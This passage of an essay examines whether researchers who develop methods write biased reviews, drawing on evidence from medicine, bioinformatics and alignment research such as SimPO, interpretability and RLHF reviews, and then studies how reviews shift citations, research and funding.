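Reviewers who gain nothing from a verdict have no reason to distort it. *The Need for Robust Critique of Arts and Health Research* quotes a writer who would ideally exclude both subject experts and people with a financial interest from systematic reviews. But neutrality is hard to find or confirm. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) classified authors as neutral if they had developed neither of the methods being compared, but admitted that they knew nothing about those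 authors' feelings or connections.

Outsiders may also treat rival methods more equally, because they have no favourite to spend extra time on. But equal treatment can still be unfair. If a reviewer spends an afternoon on each method, one that needs careful tuning will look worse than one that works with its default settings.

Finally, outsiders are less likely to decide on a conclusion before they review the evidence. *How to read a paper*, a guide for doctors, describes how the chemist Linus Pauling quoted the medical literature selectively to support his theory that vitamin C helps people live longer. When Paul Knipschild and his colleagues searched the literature systematically, they found one or two trials suggesting that the vitamin could prevent colds and far more studies that showed no benefit. Outsiders may, however, misread the studies they find. *Beyond critical appraisal* argues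 that specialists are best placed to judge a medical trial because its results make sense only in the context of clinical practice, though it warns that specialists may have conflicts of interest.

### Evidence from medicine

In *Medicine's methodological debt to the social sciences* (Oxman and Guyatt, 2014), Andy Oxman recalls that as a general practitioner in a remote community, he settled controversial questions by the prestige of a review's author, institution or journal. This often failed because equally prestigious people disagreed. As a student, he surveyed the editors of medical journals about how they judged reviews. Most relied on experts instead of methods. Only one required authors to use scientific methods and describe them, and that editor said his journal published very few reviews as a result.

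Oxman and his former supervisor, Gordon Guyatt, say their 1993 article *The Science of Reviewing Research* drew attention to the shortcomings of relying on experts. *How to read a paper* says experts are less able than non-experts to review their own subject objectively. Oxman and Guyatt's 2014 account doesn't quantify any such difference, so it can't show whether expertise itself makes reviews worse.

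Another explanation is that editors expected less of experts. Edward Huth, who edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine* from 1971 to 1990, admits in *The dependence of medical practitioners on medical reviews* that editors saw no need to question experts about their methods. An earlier editor of the journal turned down a review of blood flow in the brain because a famous specialist had never heard of its author. A more eminent journal then published it, and it became widely cited. If editors had required everyone to explain how they found and judged their evidence, the experts' reviews might have been as good as other people's.

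Non-specialists can at least check whether a review follows such rules. Oxman, Guyatt and colleagues asked three research assistants, three clinicians with research training and three experts in research methods to rate the scientific quality of reviews. Within each of the three groups, members agreed about equally well on overall quality. Most of the study's measures of agreement were above 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Agreement doesn't prove the ratings were right, and a review can follow every rule and still misjudge a treatment.

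More direct evidence concerns people who review their own studies. In *Should we trust meta-analyses with meta conflicts of interest?* (2019), Hilda Bastian describes a study of 95 systematic reviews of psychotherapies. In 34 of them, at least one author had written a study that the review included. Only two of the 34 disclosed this, both in journals that required it. The researchers also found spin, meaning conclusions that made the results sound better than they were, in 27 of the 95 reviews.

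Spin was more common in reviews that included the authors' own studies. Bastian reports an odds ratio of 2.08, which together with the totals implies spin in 13 of these 34 reviews (38%) and 14 of the other 61 (23%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 5.18, which is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of spin in self-reviews to odds about five times as high. The study is good evidence that undisclosed self-review is common, but only weak evidence that it distorts conclusions.

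### Evidence from computing

Boulesteix and her co-authors looked at articles from 2010 to 2012 in seven journals of bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. Of 59 papers on methods for classifying data, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of these introduced a new method, and none found that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

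This doesn't prove that the 43 comparisons were wrong, since researchers may abandon ideas that fail. The inventors also claimed less than the total suggests, as only about a third said their methods did better in general. Others claimed similar accuracy with another advantage, such as speed, or just similar performance.

Buchka and colleagues got closer to the answer by following the same pairs of methods over time. They studied software that prepares raw data from a device for measuring chemical marks on DNA. When the inventors of method B compare it with an older method, A, they want B to do better. Someone who later introduces method C and compares it with both has little reason to care which of A and B does better. Buchka and colleagues found 19 pairs with both kinds of comparison.

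| | Newer method won, inventors' comparisons | Newer method won, later comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each paper once | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Counting each separate test | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

A tie counts as half a win, and the second row covers 28 pairs. If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about half the time. In both rows, the new methods' lead over that baseline was about two thirds smaller in the later comparisons. The remaining third suggests that newer methods really were better on average.

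Inventors can produce this pattern without being dishonest. Buchka and colleagues point out that people look for a programming error when their own method does badly but tend to accept a bad result from a rival method. Inventors may also choose data that suit their method, or report only its best version. Luck probably contributes too, because people are more likely to publish a method that did well in its first tests, and some of those results won't hold up in later ones.

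The figures are rough. The person who extracted them knew which papers came from inventors and expected those papers to be optimistic. The team didn't search the literature systematically, counted a tiny win the same as a large one, and couldn't calculate confidence intervals because many comparisons came from the same papers. Anne-Laure Boulesteix, who co-wrote both studies, had argued publicly for neutral comparisons, so the evidence for neutrality comes partly from someone with a stake in it. But the second team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

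### What carries over to alignment research

The computing evidence applies best to surveys of preference optimization, where researchers also publish many variants and score them on shared tests. SimPO allows a small version of the same before-and-after comparison. Its inventors found that it beat DPO on both versions of Llama 3 they tried. In later studies by people who had invented neither method, SimPO beat DPO in two of eight comparisons. It won on one of the four starting models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark and, under strict scoring, at one of the four model sizes in Li's study.

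This looks like the optimism that Buchka and colleagues measured, but SimPO's inventors tested chat, while the later studies tested knowledge, reasoning and maths. Some of the gaps were also under a point, and Li's settings put SimPO at a disadvantage. To separate optimism from these other causes, someone would have to rerun the original chat tests with settings that the inventors accept.

The computing evidence is much less relevant to interpretability, where a review has to judge whether an approach is worth pursuing and researchers have no agreed score to settle this. The medical evidence is more relevant because it concerns how people interpret a body of research. But medical reviewers usually have trials of finished treatments, while alignment reviewers often have to judge early-stage methods on a few demonstrations, which leaves more room for an author's hopes to influence the verdict.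 Alignment also has fewer potential reviewers, so excluding everyone with a stake could leave nobody competent to write the review.

Experts still need an explicit method when they write reviews. Of the lessons from medicine, this one carries over best to alignment, and it applies to the field's many narrative reviews, whether method developers or outsiders write them.

### Testing the simple claim on nine reviews

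The table compares nine of the reviews from earlier sections. Each covers work by at least one of its own authors, so the comparison can show how developers behave as reviewers but not whether outsiders would have done better.

| Review | Authors' stake and any known commissioner | Selection of works | New experiment | Treatment of rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Had built interpretable models | Narrative | None | Rejects explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions |
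| Räuker and colleagues | Two had developed a way to find attacks | Narrative | None | Criticize most of the field and cite that method as useful |
| Casper and colleagues | Several had developed ways to learn from feedback | Narrative | None | Present their own and other people's work as ways to improve RLHF |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Many had developed methods under review; Schmidt Sciences commissioned it | Narrative | None | Are hardest on a method that some of them had helped develop |
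| Barez and colleagues (2026) | Some had published work under review | Narrative | Code that reproduces earlier findings | Compare six research approaches and propose their own evaluation framework |
| Liu and colleagues on unlearning | Several had developed methods | Narrative | None | Favour one method by co-authors and doubt another |
| Bogen and colleagues | Some had developed methods | Narrative | None | Leave detailed comparisons to other surveys |
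| Wang and colleagues on guardrails | Five of six had developed SelfDefend | Classified 45 guardrails | Tested nine guardrails | Report both good and bad results for SelfDefend |
| Röttger and colleagues | Three of the four had helped create a dataset under review | Public call, with written rules | None | Rate no datasets |

Rudin's paper, which relies on models she helped build, would be typical if developers simply favoured their own methods. The survey by Räuker and colleagues also partly fits that claim.

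The mechanistic interpretability review is evidence against the idea that method developers use reviews to promote their own work, because Sharkey and colleagues are hardest on sparse dictionary learning, their own field's most popular tool. Wang and colleagues also published a poor result for their own guardrail. Liu and colleagues' unlearning review is mixed evidence, since they favour some co-authors' method and doubt that of others. They also leave out co-author Peter Hase's result on locating facts, which a review designed to promote its authors' work would have included.

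It may be more accurate to say that developers favour whatever they are working on now. By the time Sharkey and his co-authors criticized sparse dictionaries, several of them had moved on to parameter decomposition. This would also explain why Boulesteix and her co-authors worry more about a method published six months ago than about older work. But the idea rests on very few cases, and testing it would require a much larger set of reviews.

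On this evidence, whether developers or outsiders write better reviews depends on the kind of review. Developers are especially useful for open-problems papers, because they know where their methods fail and will sometimes say so, as Sharkey and colleagues show. For a ranking of rival methods, outsiders should choose and run the tests, because inventors' optimism skews those results most measurably.

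### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is for authors to declare their interests, including non-financial ones. Journals probably have to require this, since almost nobody did so voluntarily in the psychotherapy reviews. In alignment, readers need to know which of the reviewed methods each author invented or maintains, as well as who employs them. A short table could list the methods. Bastian adds that authors can benefit financially, if indirectly, when a review helps them win funding for the kind of study it recommends. That risk is particularly relevant to open-problems papers, whose main purpose is to recommend research.

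Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A stronger rule would keep review authors from selecting or grading their own studies. Bastian calls this the obvious minimum, but she notes that selecting studies, grading them, extracting data and making recommendations are most of a reviewer's work, so she doubts that a study's author should have much of a role in the review. Alignment researchers probably can't go that far, but a review with 29 authors could assign the section on sparse autoencoders to people who had never developed one and let the developers correct factual errors.

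Adversarial co-authorship puts people who disagree on the same team, to stop any one side from using the review to promote its views. Bastian says that Gøtzsche and Ioannidis, in *Content area experts as authors* (2012), describe seeing this kind of promotion when they wrote meta-analyses with the original researchers. She is not convinced that adding people with different views removes the problem. Opponents may also agree on wording so vague that it hides their dispute. Working together is more likely to help if they first agree on a test and on what result would change their minds.

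Signed dissent, such as a paragraph from a co-author who thinks feature splitting is harmless, directly addresses vague wording. It takes almost no effort and lets a large group publish without pretending to agree. But a doctoral student may not want to contradict a senior co-author in print, so a lack of dissents wouldn't prove that everyone agreed.

Neutral comparisons do the most to improve the evidence itself. Boulesteix and her co-authors call a comparison neutral if it is the paper's main purpose, its authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and measures on rational grounds. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* applies these conditions when selecting benchmarks of biology software, and also excludes those that cover three tools or fewer. *Experiments in Computing* similarly says that researchers shouldn't be able to choose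 the rival system, data, criteria or settings to suit their own system.

Neutral comparisons can still mislead. Boulesteix and her co-authors found that these comparisons often use too few datasets, with a median of five, and that a different choice of datasets can change which method wins. Neutral comparisons also bring less prestige than new methods, and many journals give them little consideration. For preference training, at least, they need not be expensive to run, as Li's study of small models showed.

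The best arrangement would use developers' knowledge without letting them control the result. Each team could submit its recommended settings before testing, and outsiders could then choose the data, run every method and publish all the scores. Under those rules, Li would have run SimPO with its inventors' recommended settings, and the inventors would have had no say in which tests counted.

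## How reviews redirect citations, research and funding

A review author's stake in a method matters more if reviews change what other researchers read, work on and win grants for. The effect on citations is the easiest to measure, and the largest study of it finds that most papers lose citations after a review covers them.

### What happens to the papers a review cites

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, followed about 5.9 million articles that 1,155 journals published between 1990 and 2016. They counted a paper as a review only if it appeared in an Annual Reviews journal, whose editors invite established experts to sum up a topic. These reviews cited about 9% of the articles.

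A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because citations to most papers peak around the fifth year and then fall anyway. McMahan and McFarland therefore fitted a model that gives each article its own rise and fall and looks for a break after a review cites it. In simplified form:

log(expected citations per year) = the article's usual curve + β × log₂(1 + number of reviews)

The model leaves out citations from the reviews themselves. It controls for the journal's impact factor, the article's length and its "reviewability", which measures how often other authors cited the article alongside reviewed work when the review had left it out.

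The first review to cite an average article reduces its later citations by 11% (β = −0.119, and e^(−0.119) ≈ 0.89). Most articles in the data never appeared in a review, which may pull this estimate towards zero. Among articles that reviews did cite, the median loss was 38%, so a paper on course for ten citations a year would get about six.

Times Higher Education's *Literature reviews ‘poach attention’ from original research* (2021) gave 38% as the average loss for each review. It is a median, and the model's log scale means that the same proportional loss recurs only at the third review and then the seventh. (McMahan and McFarland put an average article's loss after three reviews at about 30%, but their log scale gives 21%.)

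About 30% of the reviewed articles gained citations after a review, and roughly 12% of those (under 4% of all reviewed articles) more than doubled their total.

Because the estimate comes from a model rather than an experiment, it can't establish that reviews cause the drop in citations. If editors tend to commission a review just as a topic matures, citations to the topic's individual papers might have fallen anyway, and the reviewability measure can only partly correct for this. The database also excludes conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work, so the 38% loss may not apply to a paper on sparse autoencoders.

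### How reviews join scattered communities

To see where the attention went, McMahan and McFarland built a network of the papers each review cited. They linked two papers whenever a third cited both, and compared the links in the seven years before the review with those in the seven years after.

Before a review, the papers typically formed several tight clusters with few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and more of the links ran through a few central papers, often ones that had already connected two or more clusters. For example, a 1997 review covered separate groups of researchers who modelled the climate and its economic and political effects. Within seven years, other authors were citing the groups' work together, mostly alongside a few bridging papers.

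Fields may consolidate like this even without a review. McMahan and McFarland matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles from other journals, based on the network, age and popularity of their references. Without matching, clustering fell by 0.208 standard deviations more after a review than after an ordinary article. With matching, the difference was 0.070, so about two thirds of the apparent effect disappeared. The difference in how closely the papers were linked shrank less, from 0.145 to 0.109.

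Many of the matched articles were themselves reviews, published in less prestigious venues. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an Annual Reviews article beyond that of an ordinary review, and it may understate the overall effect of reviewing. The advantage for bridging papers was also small. A paper near the top for both centrality and bridging gained a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality.

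Annual Reviews authors cited their own work more than other authors did, but McMahan and McFarland found no clear sign that a review gave its authors' own papers an extra boost in citations. In *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?*, McMahan (2021) still warns that reviews present a field from their authors' perspective and could reinforce existing barriers of gender or race.

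### Why lost citations do not mean lost influence

If an engineer learns about a training method from a review, uses it, and cites only the review, the paper that introduced the method loses a citation. Its citation count is then the same as if the engineer had ignored the method.

In his newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, Matt Clancy surveyed the evidence and found that reviews from 2012 received about 2.3 times as many academic citations as ordinary articles, and 1.8 times as many citations from policy documents. He cautions that citation isn't the same as influence, and that reviews may record changes in a field without causing them, much as newspapers record events.

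The best evidence against that possibility comes from an experiment with Wikipedia. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned graduate students to write 98 articles on chemistry and econometrics, then published a random half of them. Papers cited in the published articles later received 91% more citations than papers cited in the unpublished ones. Because the selection was random, the difference is good evidence that a summary can change what researchers read.

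This result and the 38% loss could come from the same behaviour, even though they seem to conflict. Few researchers are willing to cite Wikipedia, so someone who finds a paper there cites the paper. An Annual Reviews article is respectable enough to cite instead of the paper.

### Naming a problem

In July 2023 Casper and colleagues listed the difficulty of evaluating reward models among the problems with RLHF. Eight months later Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) released *RewardBench*, which they called the first toolkit for benchmarking such models. Its main dataset has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better reply higher. In some coding items, the two replies differ by a single bug.

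The *RewardBench* paper doesn't cite the review, though the timing suggests that the review prompted the benchmark. The paper gives practical reasons for creating the benchmark. Several new preference datasets had no test sets, and reward models could reach only 60 to 70% accuracy on older test sets because the human annotators disagreed.

The RLHF review is indirectly linked to *RewardBench*. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, cite the review in their introduction and aim to go "beyond the challenges" it proposed. They then call for tests of reward models in categories such as reasoning and factuality, which is close to what *RewardBench* became. Thomas Gilbert co-wrote both papers, and the *RewardBench* team thanks him for early discussions that "helped motivate this project".

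So the review's concerns may have reached the benchmark through one of the review's authors. But Lambert, Gilbert and Zick had already worked together in 2022 on Reward Reports, a way to document reinforcement learning systems, so Gilbert may have had this interest before the review. Other researchers were also examining reward models directly in 2023. Shen and others had a preprint by October on whether the models score consistently, and *RewardBench* cites two more studies from that year. The benchmark would probably have appeared without the review, though perhaps later or in a different form.

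Research on the problem has continued. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new human prompts to build a harder test, on which models scored about 20 points lower on average. This later work fits either explanation, since researchers build on a useful benchmark whatever prompted it.

A citation count wouldn't show which research the review prompted. It would include *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), which cites the review but may not have been prompted by it. It would also leave out *RewardBench*, which credits one of the review's co-authors but doesn't cite the review.

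### Sorting problems by promise

A review can also steer researchers through its judgments about where work is likely to succeed. Casper and colleagues called the evaluation of reward models a tractable problem and reward hacking a fundamental one. Researchers later worked on evaluation, which is consistent with their having followed these labels.

They also had ordinary reasons to choose it. Running the *RewardBench* evaluation takes about 1,000 hours on A100 processors, much less computing than training a large model, and researchers can recognize a manageable project without a review. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick grouped their questions under data, model and optimization, not by tractability. These headings resemble the review's division into feedback, reward model and policy, but anyone who followed RLHF step by step might arrive at something similar.

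The interpretability review's influence is easier to trace, because later work on parameter decomposition cited the review. But some of the review's authors were already developing that method, so the review can't have started that line of work, though it may have helped recruit people to it.

Later authors sometimes adopt a review's categories. Kalai and colleagues, for example, took the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination from Ji and colleagues' survey. But they needed some way to separate kinds of error, and their use of these terms is not evidence that the survey changed which problem they studied.

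### Giving funders a list

A funder can easily turn the headings of an open-problems paper into a call for proposals. For the review by Sharkey and colleagues, however, the documented link is that a funder, Schmidt Sciences, commissioned it. Schmidt Sciences was therefore already interested in mechanistic interpretability before it had the list of open problems.

This makes a match between the list and a later call hard to interpret. The funder might have backed the same topics anyway, or taken advice from the same experts. And if the list is long enough to cover 90% of the topics researchers seek funding for, about nine in ten grants will match it even if nobody at the funder has read the review.

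A call for proposals that cites the review for a topic the funder had never supported would be better evidence that the review redirected funding than the fact that the funder commissioned it. So would records showing that staff changed a budget after reading it.

An experiment that Clancy describes gives some reason to think summaries can affect spending. Nellis and others ran it with 55 people, mostly government officials and nonprofit staff, at a meeting about six trials of programmes that inform voters about politicians' performance. The trials had found no detectable effect on voting. Some participants heard about one trial and others heard a meta-analysis. The researchers then asked them how they would divide $1 million among three kinds of programme. Those who heard the meta-analysis allocated 10 to 20% less to informing voters than the others did.

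The money was hypothetical, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted the result of another trial. A meta-analysis of finished trials gives a funder much firmer guidance than a list of unsolved problems, so an open-problems paper could have a weaker effect.

### A study that could tell influence from coincidence

To find out whether a review changed a field's direction, researchers could compare the problems it listed with similar ones it left out. They would need candidates from sources that predate publication, such as earlier lists, workshop programmes and the review's own drafts. They would then pair listed and unlisted problems that had the same number of papers and the same growth before the review. People who didn't know which problems were on the list should count the later papers.

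Suppose the pairs produce these totals:

| | Papers in the two years before | Papers in the two years after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 listed problems | 100 | 180 |
| 20 unlisted problems | 100 | 150 |

Work on the listed problems grew by 80%, which looks impressive until one notices that the unlisted problems grew by 50%. The estimated effect is

(180 − 100) − (150 − 100) = 30 papers

If the review's own authors wrote 20 of those 30, only ten would suggest that it influenced anyone else.

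Even a gap of 30 could be due to chance. If papers appeared independently of one another, the gap's standard error would be about √(180 + 150), or 18, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 fewer papers to 66 more. Papers tend to appear in bursts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The study would have to combine several reviews.

The gap also doesn't measure how many papers the review added to the field. Perhaps each group would have reached 165 without the review, and the list only moved 15 papers from one group to the other, leaving the total at 330. Researchers would need to compare the field with a neighbouring one that had no new review to detect whether the total had changed.

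Matching research problems on past activity doesn't account for reviewers' foresight, which is harder to control for. Good reviewers list the problems they expect to grow, and if they are right, those problems will grow faster even if nobody reads the review. Researchers could also match on outside experts' forecasts of each problem's growth, collected before the review is published, but the reviewers may still know something the forecasters don't.

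Random assignment would deal with this. Clancy's ideal experiment is for Annual Reviews to commission many reviews and publish a random selection. An easier version is possible for an open-problems paper. Authors who have 40 problems of similar merit could draw lots to publish 20 now and the rest a year later. The delay would do the field little harm. A year is short for a new idea to become a finished paper, so the study should also count grant applications and preprints. It should also include interviews, because a search of reference lists would have missed Gilbert's part in *RewardBench*.
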